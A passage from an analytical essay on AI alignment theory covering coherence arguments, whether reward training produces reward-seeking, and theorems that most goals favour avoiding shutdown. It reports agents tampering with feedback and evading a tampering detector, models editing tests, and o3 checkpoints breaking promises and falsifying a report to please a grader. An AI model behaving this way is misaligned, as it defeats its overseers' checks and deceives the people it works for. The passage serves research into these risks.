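This construction works for a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. It also works for the system in the money pump. If that system's utility is 1 when it makes all three trades and 0 otherwise, it maximises its utility even though it loses 3. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives a version with preferences that depend on the time. Someone who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple might most want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

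Knowing that a system maximises expected utility therefore doesn't help predict what it will do, unless its possible utility functions are limited in some way. For example, it gives no reason to expect the system to resist shutdown. A robot that just twitches maximises a utility function, but unlike a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, it has no reason to avoid breaking down.

Money pumps rely on an assumption about what the agent wants, although they seem to show that some behaviour is irrational whatever it wants. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to visit Paris. Similarly, a system that trades in a circle makes a mistake only if it cares about what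 it has at the end and doesn't value the trades themselves.

Shah's argument is correct, but it doesn't imply that AI systems will lack goals. He thought people probably would build AI systems with goals, but argued that the reasons to expect this come from how people build AI, not from the theorem.

### Simple utility functions

The utility function in Shah's construction is strange because it contains a complete description of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez proposed a way to exclude such functions. He counts a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. "Best" can mean the quickest way to get a good enough prediction, or the shortest computer program that makes the prediction.

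A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" would predict the twitching robot's behaviour. So would a program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement that scores highest on Shah's utility function, but this program is much longer because it has to include the twitching pattern as well as the procedure for maximising. By contrast, "it tries to win" is a very short description of a chess program, and it allows a good player to anticipate many moves without reading the code.

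Shah replied that many people can best predict their laptops by treating them as if they had goals, but that this doesn't give them reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version about quick predictions, which depends on how much the observer knows, but a weaker one to the version about short programs. Another reader pointed out that, in both versions, we have to find out how a system behaves to check whether a utility function predicts it well, and by then we might be able to check directly for the behaviour that worries us.

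The result also depends on which behaviour the program has to predict. On CoinRun's training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it goes right" predicted the agent's behaviour about equally well. Fernandez's account narrows the range of utility functions enough to make the theorem informative, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given system meets the definition.

### Coherence as a pressure

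Grace accepted that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but objected that this shows only that no behaviour has zero probability. Coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. She also argued that behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behaviour.

In her example, an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, more than for the original membership, and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually prefers saving money and having better memberships, and weights these preferences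 differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to make the weights consistent. If it doesn't, its developers have a reason to do so. Competition could have a similar effect if wasteful systems lose out to others.

Grace guesses that such corrections usually leave a system with a more consistent version of its existing preferences. If it sometimes trades 10 blue balls for a red one and sometimes 15, it will probably settle on a rate of about 12. It is much less likely to come to prefer one exact sequence of balls, as in Shah's construction. The corrected system will probably also pursue its goals more effectively, because its actions will undermine each other less.

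She did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. It has not made humans coherent, as their answers to Yudkowsky's gambles show. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she was the main author, lists conditions that must hold for a system to correct itself. The system has to be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss has to be large enough to justify the effort. It must also respond to the loss by becoming coherent. A system with circular preferences might instead conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is the combined result of three trades that it liked.

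Training can apply the same kind of pressure from outside. If a grader deducts points for wasted money, the training algorithm will make circular purchases less likely. But this works only for waste that occurs in training and that the grader notices. A system could learn not to waste money on gym memberships and still waste it on something that never came up in training.

Richard Ngo, the first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, replied to Grace that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to be a coherent utility maximiser. Shah had shown that a definition based only on behaviour covers every system. Grace's definition appealed to internal preferences, but she explained a preference as a tendency to act in ways that favour certain outcomes, which also defines it by behaviour.

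Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. People also die if they suffer enough damage, and someone could prove theorems about health points in certain games, but neither fact shows that a person contains a quantity of health points. A surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would probably design a bad one. Ngo thought the link between the formal concept and real minds was too unclear for anyone to know what Grace's claim meant, though he did not think the claim was false.

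I think Ngo's objection limits Grace's argument without refuting it. The gym example is easy to understand because Grace tells us what the assistant prefers. For a trained network, someone would first have to identify its preferences and show that they explain its behaviour better than a list of learned habits. Grace noted that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences.

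### Is avoiding exploitation worth the cost?

Shah's objection concerns what follows if an AI maximises expected utility. A second group of objections concerns whether it would do so at all.

Bales, a philosopher, first examined the claim that violating any of the four axioms leads to a guaranteed loss. He found no argument that establishes this for continuity. Suppose a system will pay a penny to avoid any chance above zero of some terrible outcome, whether the chance is 10% or 0.0001%. Its preferences violate continuity, and many people would find them odd. But the system gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks this problem is fairly easy to fix, either by using a weaker theory without continuity or by assuming continuity for simplicity.

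He had more serious doubts about whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Company boards operate under strong competitive pressure, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a board made up of the three prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still vote this way, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits outweigh it.

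An exploiter would need to know about the circular preferences and be able to supply the goods. They could often do just as well by lying or making threats, which also work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. Circular preferences can also lead to waste without an exploiter. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. Bales accepted that events can lead an agent into such losses, but thought this would justify only limited coherence, in the situations that actually arise.

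Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. The system could put the effort into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable when there are too many possible states of the world to consider. A system with circular preferences might even have reason to keep them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could train a successor that prefers A to C, but that successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

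Bales concluded that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. This conclusion is much weaker than premise 2 of Yudkowsky's argument taken literally. It is closer to Yudkowsky's claim about how the AI would appear to people, since the pressure is strongest in the situations people see most often. It gives little support to a safety proof that has to hold in rare situations.

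### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes premise 1. It argues that none of the usually cited theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

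Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. They can still choose, perhaps by tossing a coin, but no single utility function represents their preferences, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same utility, and the egg plus a dollar would then have to be better than the album.

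Preferential gaps seem to allow a money pump. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since they don't prefer either. They might then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and end up with the egg they started with but a dollar poorer.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposed a rule that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. After swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. He argued that, given some further assumptions, an agent that follows this rule avoids every money pump for completeness without ever acting against its preferences. If so, an agent can avoid these losses without maximising expected utility.

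Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending money-pump arguments, objected that the agent has no reason to follow the rule. When it chooses between the album and the egg, the option of the egg plus the dollar is no longer available, so that option should not affect its choice. He added that an agent could also avoid the money pump by having complete preferences. Thornley replied that Premise 1 is a claim about what will happen to an agent with incomplete preferences, not about what rationality requires. The premise is false if such an agent could plausibly follow the rule, even without a good reason.

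Thornley's reply seems right to me, since the aim is to predict AI systems, not judge them. Other readers asked whether the rule eventually makes preferences complete, because each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices. Thornley agreed that this could happen once the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time. The rule also requires memory, so a language model that keeps no record of earlier conversations could make the first swap in one conversation and the second in another.

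The argument does not show that agents with incomplete preferences are safe. A chess robot might have a preferential gap between two styles of play and still prefer winning more games to winning fewer. It would have the same reason as before to disable its off switch.

### Preferences about outcomes

To restore the argument, we could add the assumption that the system cares only about outcomes. Formally, its utility depends on the state of the world at the end of a history and not on the actions that led there:

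U(h) = V(final state of h).

Any two histories that end in the same state must then have the same utility. In the first money pump, trading in a circle leaves the system with C and 97, while refusing to trade leaves it with C and 100. If V is higher when the system has more money, trading in a circle is a mistake. Shah's construction no longer works for every policy, because the utility can't depend on whether the system took the actions that π would take. The construction would work again if the state contained a log of the system's actions.

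This assumption is still not enough to predict that a system will try to survive and gain resources. A system whose utility function rewards only winning one game of chess today would gain little from a second data centre. Bales suggests that such predictions need a "broadly-scoped" utility function, which covers long periods and large areas and is hard to satisfy, such as one that gives a point for every game of chess won, at any time and in any place.

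A capable system need not care only about outcomes. Developers often want an assistant to follow rules about its own actions, such as never forging a signature, however useful the forgery would be. An assistant that follows this rule can be coherent even though it cares about more than outcomes. Chess programs that play far better than any person choose only among legal moves and do not try to win by acquiring more hardware.

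Evidence about training could make the assumption more or less plausible for a particular system. If only the final result is graded, such as whether code passes its tests, training favours whatever policies achieve that result. If human raters also judge how the system behaved along the way, training may also favour rules about actions. But the CoinRun agent learned to move right even though its reward depended only on an outcome.

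Tests of behaviour would be more direct. Researchers could block a system's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another, or offer it different routes to the same result and see whether it treats them as equally good. Consistent choices, which researchers have measured in language models, are not enough, since a system that always picks the option labelled "A" is perfectly consistent. A better test would estimate V from some of the system's choices, use it to predict choices in unfamiliar situations, and compare the predictions with those of a simpler rule such as "go right".

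Researchers could also look inside the network for a representation of the outcome. If altering that representation changed the system's plans as V predicts, their evidence for a preference would not come from behaviour alone. Ngo found this kind of evidence missing from Grace's account.

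## Does training on a reward make a system pursue it?

If a trained system maximises anything, the obvious candidate is its training reward, because developers choose the reward and the training algorithm changes the system to earn more of it. Many analysts therefore assume that the system's objective is the reward function and work out what a system that maximises it would do. Whether this assumption is justified depends partly on how the algorithm uses the reward.

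### How reward changes a network

Most developers who apply reinforcement learning to language models use some form of policy gradient. In the simplest version, a network in state s takes action a with probability π_θ(a | s), where θ stands for all of its parameters. A grader gives the action a reward r, and the algorithm changes the parameters:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability of the action, points in the direction that raises the action's probability fastest. The learning rate α is a small number that the developers set. The reward multiplies the whole change, so a large reward produces a large step, a reward of zero produces none, and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction.

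Suppose a robot either puts a can in the bin or leaves it on the floor. Its policy has one parameter, z, and it bins the can with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). z starts at 0, so this probability is 50%. If the robot bins the can, the gradient of the log-probability of that action is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 10, z rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability that the robot bins the next can rises to 62%. A reward of 1 would have raised it to only 51%.

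The robot's network never receives the reward of 10. The training algorithm uses it outside the network to set how much z changes, and afterwards z represents only a tendency to bin cans. A larger network might come to represent reward, but the formula doesn't require it to. If developers deleted the reward function after training, the robot would keep binning cans.

Methods used in practice, such as PPO, limit the size of each change and compare the reward received with the reward expected, but reward plays the same role in them.

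### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that trained systems do not, in general, try to get reward. He claimed that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also claimed that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because it strengthens some computations in the network and weakens others rather than ranking outcomes.

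Turner proposed that a system is a "reward optimiser" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and the robot might later work out what the button does. A reward optimiser would then press the button itself and leave the rubbish. Turner expected the robot to ignore the button, because training had strengthened the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up, but had never strengthened any computations about the button.

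One objection is that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, and so must select policies that care about reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward. For example, the CoinRun agent earned reward only for coins but learned to run right. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, which is not what most people mainly pursue.

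Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will converge to an optimal policy, which would pursue reward wherever it was available. But they hold only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. If the robot never presses the button, the algorithm can't reinforce pressing it. Turner accepted that a robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, so he advised keeping the button out of reach.

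He also argued that a capable robot that cared about rubbish would deliberately avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else. This is the weakest of his arguments here, because it assumes that the robot already has a learned goal about rubbish and plans to protect it, much as Omohundro and Bostrom assumed of their agents.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment.

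### Systems that plan, and systems that learn to

Some systems search for high-reward outputs while running. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model may not represent reward, but the system as a whole selects its output by reward because its developers built it to.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, is a harder case. It searches through continuations of a game and uses a neural network to estimate how good each position is. Critics of Turner argued that the reward for winning is plainly its target, because with enough search it would reach the actual ends of games, and errors in the network's estimates would stop affecting its choices. Programs of this kind also give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, if that makes the win more certain, which suggests that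 they are not pursuing a proxy such as captured pieces. Turner replied that in practice the program's choices depend mostly on the learned estimates, which might track something that is only correlated with winning.

The two sides agreed about how AlphaZero works but not about how much of its play comes from the search. His test can't settle this, because winning is both the task and the reward in AlphaZero's games, and they have no equivalent of the robot's button.

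A second reply is more damaging to Turner's argument, because it applies to the methods he had in mind. If a small network repeatedly chooses between two levers and only the left one gives a reward, policy-gradient training will teach it to pull the left lever. If the levers then swap, it will keep pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behaviour. But suppose the same algorithm trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, on many games in which the levers swap without warning. Once trained, this network will change levers after a few failures, with no further change to its parameters.

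Policy gradients produced both networks, and the second one follows the reward. So a model-free algorithm can produce a system that acts on information about reward, if the system receives that information and using it increases its reward. The second network may not have anything like a desire for reward, since the rule "switch after five failures" would produce the same behaviour. But Turner's mechanism doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

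Language models are more like the second network than the first. They learn during pretraining what graders and rewards are, and many of their tasks contain clues about how someone will score the answer. Turner later said he had not understood this in 2022. He had assumed that a system would start with no thoughts about reward, so training would have none to strengthen.

Another commentator pointed out that researchers also select algorithms, discarding those that earn little reward and improving those that earn a lot, so trained systems may look more like reward maximisers as methods improve. This is a good reason to expect high scores on the tasks researchers use, but a weaker reason to expect systems to want reward, because selecting for high scores also selects for whatever accompanies them on those tasks.

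### Same feedback, different behaviour

Even if we know exactly what feedback a system received, we may also need to know the training algorithm to tell what the system learned to do. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with agents that can tamper with their own feedback.

In the simplest example, an agent has two actions. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the tampering action, but tampering adds 10 to the agent's next feedback. An ordinary learner gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so it receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper.

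Uesato and colleagues changed the procedure so that the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and gets feedback on the other. The extra 10 points are now equally likely whichever action the feedback is on, so they no longer favour tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, the extra points add an average of 5 to the feedback on either action, which gives 1 + 5 = 6 for the good action and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering.

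This works with policy gradients. In Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the feedback for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, it can fail. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second half:

| | Average feedback on the good action | Average feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| First half (extra points average 9) | 10 | 9 |
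| Second half (extra points average 1) | 2 | 1 |
| All feedback pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The good action scores higher than tampering in each half but much lower overall. When the agent tampers often, it also asks about tampering often, so most of its questions about tampering coincide with the extra points. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making the agent learn more from each answer about an action it rarely asks about. In the example, this makes the two halves count equally, so the good action averages 6 and tampering averages 5.

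Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates, using the same feedback function for all of them. With the correction, the agent's estimates favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs. This happened in 15% of runs without the correction and in none with the ordinary learner. Most earlier work on tampering assumed that the agent maximises a known utility function. Uesato and colleagues argued that analysts should instead derive the agent's behaviour from the algorithm.

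They also trained neural networks in a simulated 3D world, where agents collected apples and the distance between two movable blocks recorded their feedback. An ordinary agent moved the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent whose feedback was out of reach earned 14.8. When the researchers added a penalty for detected tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, often evading the detector. A policy-gradient agent with separate questions and actions disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent that had nothing to gain from moving them, and earned 13.7.

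The ordinary agent chose reward over the task, so it behaved as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, at least in this world. It used a form of Q-learning, which his later note excludes, and it could reach its "button" throughout training, a situation he had warned against. It did not need a concept of reward to behave this way, because training could reinforce moving a block like any other action.

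The guarantee for separate questions and actions assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every action equally. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, a system might find a way to raise the score of only the action it was taking. They also suggested that researchers might eventually need to examine the trained models as well as the algorithm.

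### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes that a pattern of thought gains influence over an AI system if it leads to behaviour that causes training to select that pattern. Selection can work through reward, but also in other ways, such as when developers fine-tune a model on data that includes some of its own writing.

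Suppose a coding model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. It might write good code because it wants the reward, because it wants the code to work, or because it wants its developers to deploy it so that it can pursue some other goal later. If all three motives lead to the same code, they earn the same reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the behaviour "highly fit" in each case.

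Training on reward can narrow down a system's possible motives without determining which one it develops. That also depends on which patterns the network already had or could easily acquire, which is much harder to predict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seekers seriously should also take several similar motives seriously, and that these carry different risks.

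Systems with different motives may behave the same way in training and very differently later. A system that aims to write working code will probably keep doing so when nobody is checking, while one that aims to be deployed may stop once it has been deployed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this point and adds that the behavioral selection model has an important limitation. It leaves out reflection, although a system that thinks about its own motives might change them in ways that training never selected for.

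### Does reward hacking settle the matter?

Language models often get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might put the expected answers in the program instead of calculating them, or edit the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people took it as proof that trained models pursue reward.

Turner replied that the term covers two different things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the grader. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. He thought nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming, which he had not ruled out in his 2022 argument. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step into editing its own reward function.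 The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Specification gaming does not show that a model is pursuing reward, because a model that has learned to edit tests may have learned only that, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. It is not evidence against reward optimisation either, since a model pursuing reward would often game its tests too. Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help. As Turner noted, "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, a phrase copied from texts about AI, a step towards some other goal, or a statement of the model's final goal.

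Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models already contain information about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training will not produce it unless developers aim for it. His prediction would be wrong only if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal.

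### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this prediction to measure reward-seeking in OpenAI models. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models.

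The researchers gave the model a belief about what the grader rewards by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. Stating this in the prompt would not have been enough, because the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each preference they described. The documents explained what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so that the model could not imitate what it read.

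An early version of the method failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support EU law. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might adopt whatever behaviour the grader rewards because it assumes users want that too.

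Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature f and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy's work has feature f, the measure is

R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f).

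A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader. That existing preference means that a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the gap in a single model.

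### Promises and graders

The main experiment used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run trained the model only for capabilities, with no safety training.

In one task, a model needed a restricted tool to finish some code. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. It could then keep its promise and fail, or break it and complete the task. The researchers ran each version about 300 times and recorded how often it broke the promise:

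| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards task completion (87%). Those documents therefore changed little, possibly because the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Nearly all of the effect came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate. But this would affect both copies of a model, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap between them was so much larger late in training. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint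 in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues also measured trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership and EU law as training went on. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

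The researchers then tested two models that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks with a flawed grader. They measured whether the models wrote lists in the style that the documents said OpenAI's grader preferred. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards that style was 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training and 86 after it. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the model something broader than how to edit them. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 points to 15, but a description of OpenAI's grader may have little relevance to a model that OpenAI did not make. These figures cover only one feature of style in short Python tasks.

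Some evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents more hackable and less hackable environments differently. When Anthropic altered the model's activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This network therefore represented its grader and used that representation, although the policy-gradient formula doesn't require a network to do so.

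### What the experiment decides

The late o3 checkpoint was reward-seeking in these tasks, because its beliefs about the grader guided its behaviour even when this went against the leadership's wishes. Turner's account of policy gradients is still correct, but it doesn't justify assuming that reward will generally play little part in language models' motives. The trend also suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, although the evidence comes from a single training run.

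The experiment did not test Turner's prediction. When a copy broke its promise because it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, it both got the reward and completed the task, so either could have been its goal. The other condition comes closer, since the late checkpoint usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But it could have valued the honesty as well as the approval, and Turner's prediction requires tampering with the reward signal, which it did not do.

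The checkpoint also did not behave exactly like a utility maximiser. A system that was fully convinced by the documents and cared only about the grader's approval would have always broken its promise in one condition and never in the other. Imperfect learning may explain some of the difference from this pattern, because the fine-tuned models did not always recall the documents when they mattered. Assuming that the late checkpoint seeks reward would still predict its choices in this task much better than assuming that it keeps its promises. The remaining errors would matter for a guarantee, as would the fact that reward-seeking depends on context. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, and warn that a model might think about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation.

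The measure also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would follow the grader in these experiments. Their behaviour might differ if researchers used the same kind of documents to convince a model that the grader's scores no longer affected its training or deployment. A model that pursued approval for its own sake would still try to score well, while one that pursued it to protect its goals would no longer have a reason to.

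## Do theorems on power-seeking and shutdown cover learned goals?

A trained system might learn to pursue a grader's approval, some other goal, or no goal at all, and researchers usually can't tell which. This uncertainty would matter less if almost every goal led to the same behaviour. That idea is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and several theorems make it precise. Instead of stipulating a single objective, they consider a large set of possible objectives and establish how many favour a given action.

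### Counting reward functions

The best-known of these theorems is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its lead author, Alex Turner, later argued that trained systems do not generally pursue reward. The theorem concerns a Markov decision process in which the analyst knows the states and where each action leads, but not the agent's reward function.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. Take a probability distribution over reward functions. For each function R, let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can get when it starts in state s. Then

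power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state collects 1/2 per step on average, so that state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can also move to a second state and stay there, it collects 2/3 on average, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. Power in this sense means having options, and need not involve control over anyone else.

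The result depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewards only being off, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues use orbits to make a claim about "most" reward functions without choosing a distribution. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms, and then stays in that state forever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, and together they make up one orbit. The agent shuts down only if the shutdown state has the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of the assignments. In the other 18, it avoids shutdown.

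An action "tends to be optimal" in this framework if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions rank it above the alternative as below it. The proof pairs reward functions. If a function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of the rooms makes that room best instead. No two functions share a partner, so the functions that make shutdown best can't outnumber those that make a room best.

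Turner and colleagues prove a result of this kind for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to settle in any one state if they could settle in others. They may pass through a state on the way to others, but they cannot leave shutdown, so they tend to avoid it altogether. In the game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states and stay in them. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

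Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They accept that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function rather than pick one at random from an orbit.

### Procedures that do not maximise

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that do not choose optimally. Their theorem covers any procedure that uses a list of numbers, θ, to choose an action. The list might contain rewards, but the procedure need not maximise them.

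Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restate the main condition. Suppose there are n ways of rearranging θ, each of which turns any list that leads to shutdown into one that leads to something else. Suppose also that no two of them ever produce the same list. Then every list that leads to shutdown comes with n lists that avoid it. If we set ties aside, the share of lists that avoid shutdown is at least

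n/(n + 1).

In the example, the shutdown state can swap rewards with any of three rooms, so n is 3. These swaps turn each of the 6 reward orders that favour shutdown into 3 that don't, so 18 of the 24 orders, or 3/4, don't favour shutdown. With nine rooms, the bound would be 9/10.

The theorem applies even if the agent isn't sensible. A procedure that always chooses the state with the lowest reward also avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders. But the choice must depend on θ. The theorem does not apply to a system that has learned to stop whenever someone says "stop" if rearranging the rewards of later states doesn't change that behaviour.

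In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) claims that useful training processes are often retargetable in this way. This is plausible, because a training process that could teach only one behaviour would not be much use. But developers don't choose training set-ups at random, so counting the possible set-ups that lead to shutdown avoidance does not give the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown.

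### Goals that fit the training data

Neither theorem describes what training does. Turner's argument that trained systems may not pursue reward therefore casts doubt on applying his own theorems to them. Krakovna and Kramar address this objection. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, and that training affects which goals it is likely to learn. They assume instead that it learns some goal consistent with its behaviour in training.

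The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each training state is the best one. In CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

Now the agent enters a situation it never met in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state whose reward it collects once, or it can do something else. Krakovna and Kramar assume it can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states ahead then have no effect on how it behaved in training, so we can rearrange them without leaving the training-compatible set.

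Let r₀ be the reward for shutdown, r the reward for a room, and V the agent's expected number of visits to that room, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is optimal, then r₀ ≥ V·r, so r₀ ≥ r when V is more than 1 and r is not negative. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth V·r₀ and shutdown only r, so the agent stays on. The same swap works for every room with V above 1, so if there are n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

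With a discount factor of 0.9, a room that the agent enters at once and never leaves has V = 10. Suppose the shutdown state and three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 40, in some order. If the shutdown state has the reward of 40, shutdown is worth 40 and the best room is worth 10 × 3 = 30, so the agent shuts down. In any other order, a room is worth 400, so the agent stays on. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders, which is exactly the bound of 3/4. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, shutdown is worth at most 4 and the best room at least 30, so the agent always stays on.

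The table compares this with the earlier model, in which the agent stays in the shutdown state and goes on collecting its reward.

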